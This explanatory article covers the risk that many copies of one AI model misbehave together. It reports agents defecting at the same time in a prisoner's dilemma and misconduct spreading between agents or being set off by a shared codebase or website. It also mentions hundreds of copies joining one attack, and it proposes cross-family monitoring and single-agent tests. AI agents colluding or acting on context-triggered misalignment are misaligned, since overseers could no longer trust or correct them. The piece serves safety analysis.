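Copies of one model share many ordinary errors, and they can also betray each other simultaneously. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but are tempted to betray each other, Anthropic found that its agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

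Anderson describes two ways serious misconduct could become this widespread. Agents might pass a harmful idea to each other, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's main codebase or a popular website, might set off the same behavior in all of them. Either could happen if the model is misaligned only in certain contexts, even if it doesn't pursue a hidden goal everywhere. Anderson therefore argues that evidence against consistent hidden goals cannot show that a company's agents are safe, and recommends using a different model, ideally from another family, to monitor them.

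Anthropic recognizes misalignment of this kind but has judged it limited. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from February includes "limited context-dependent misalignment" in its case for safety, and another Anthropic risk assessment has a section on what constrains the spread of such misalignment. In July, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. By September, it had raised the rating to low because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave.

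Anderson finds the company's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but he thinks its August risk report underestimates the chance of very widespread failures in the places where they would do most harm. He also expects many of the report's arguments to weaken as models become more capable and companies train them more in groups.

Evidence on how easily misconduct spreads is limited. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. This finding supports Anthropic's view, but he suggests that ideas planted by researchers may spread less readily than those that arise in real groups. The Hugging Face attack shows that hundreds of copies can join in the same misconduct, but not how much of it spread from agent to agent.

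Single-agent tests could provide much of the missing evidence about triggers in a shared environment. A developer could run one agent many times in each of many codebases and check whether the misconduct is concentrated in a few of them. If 1% of all runs go wrong and the codebase makes no difference, two runs in the same codebase will both go wrong about 0.01% of the time. If both go wrong 0.5% of the time instead, then when one copy misbehaves, another in the same codebase also does so half the time. Measuring how misconduct passes from one agent to another would still require a real group.
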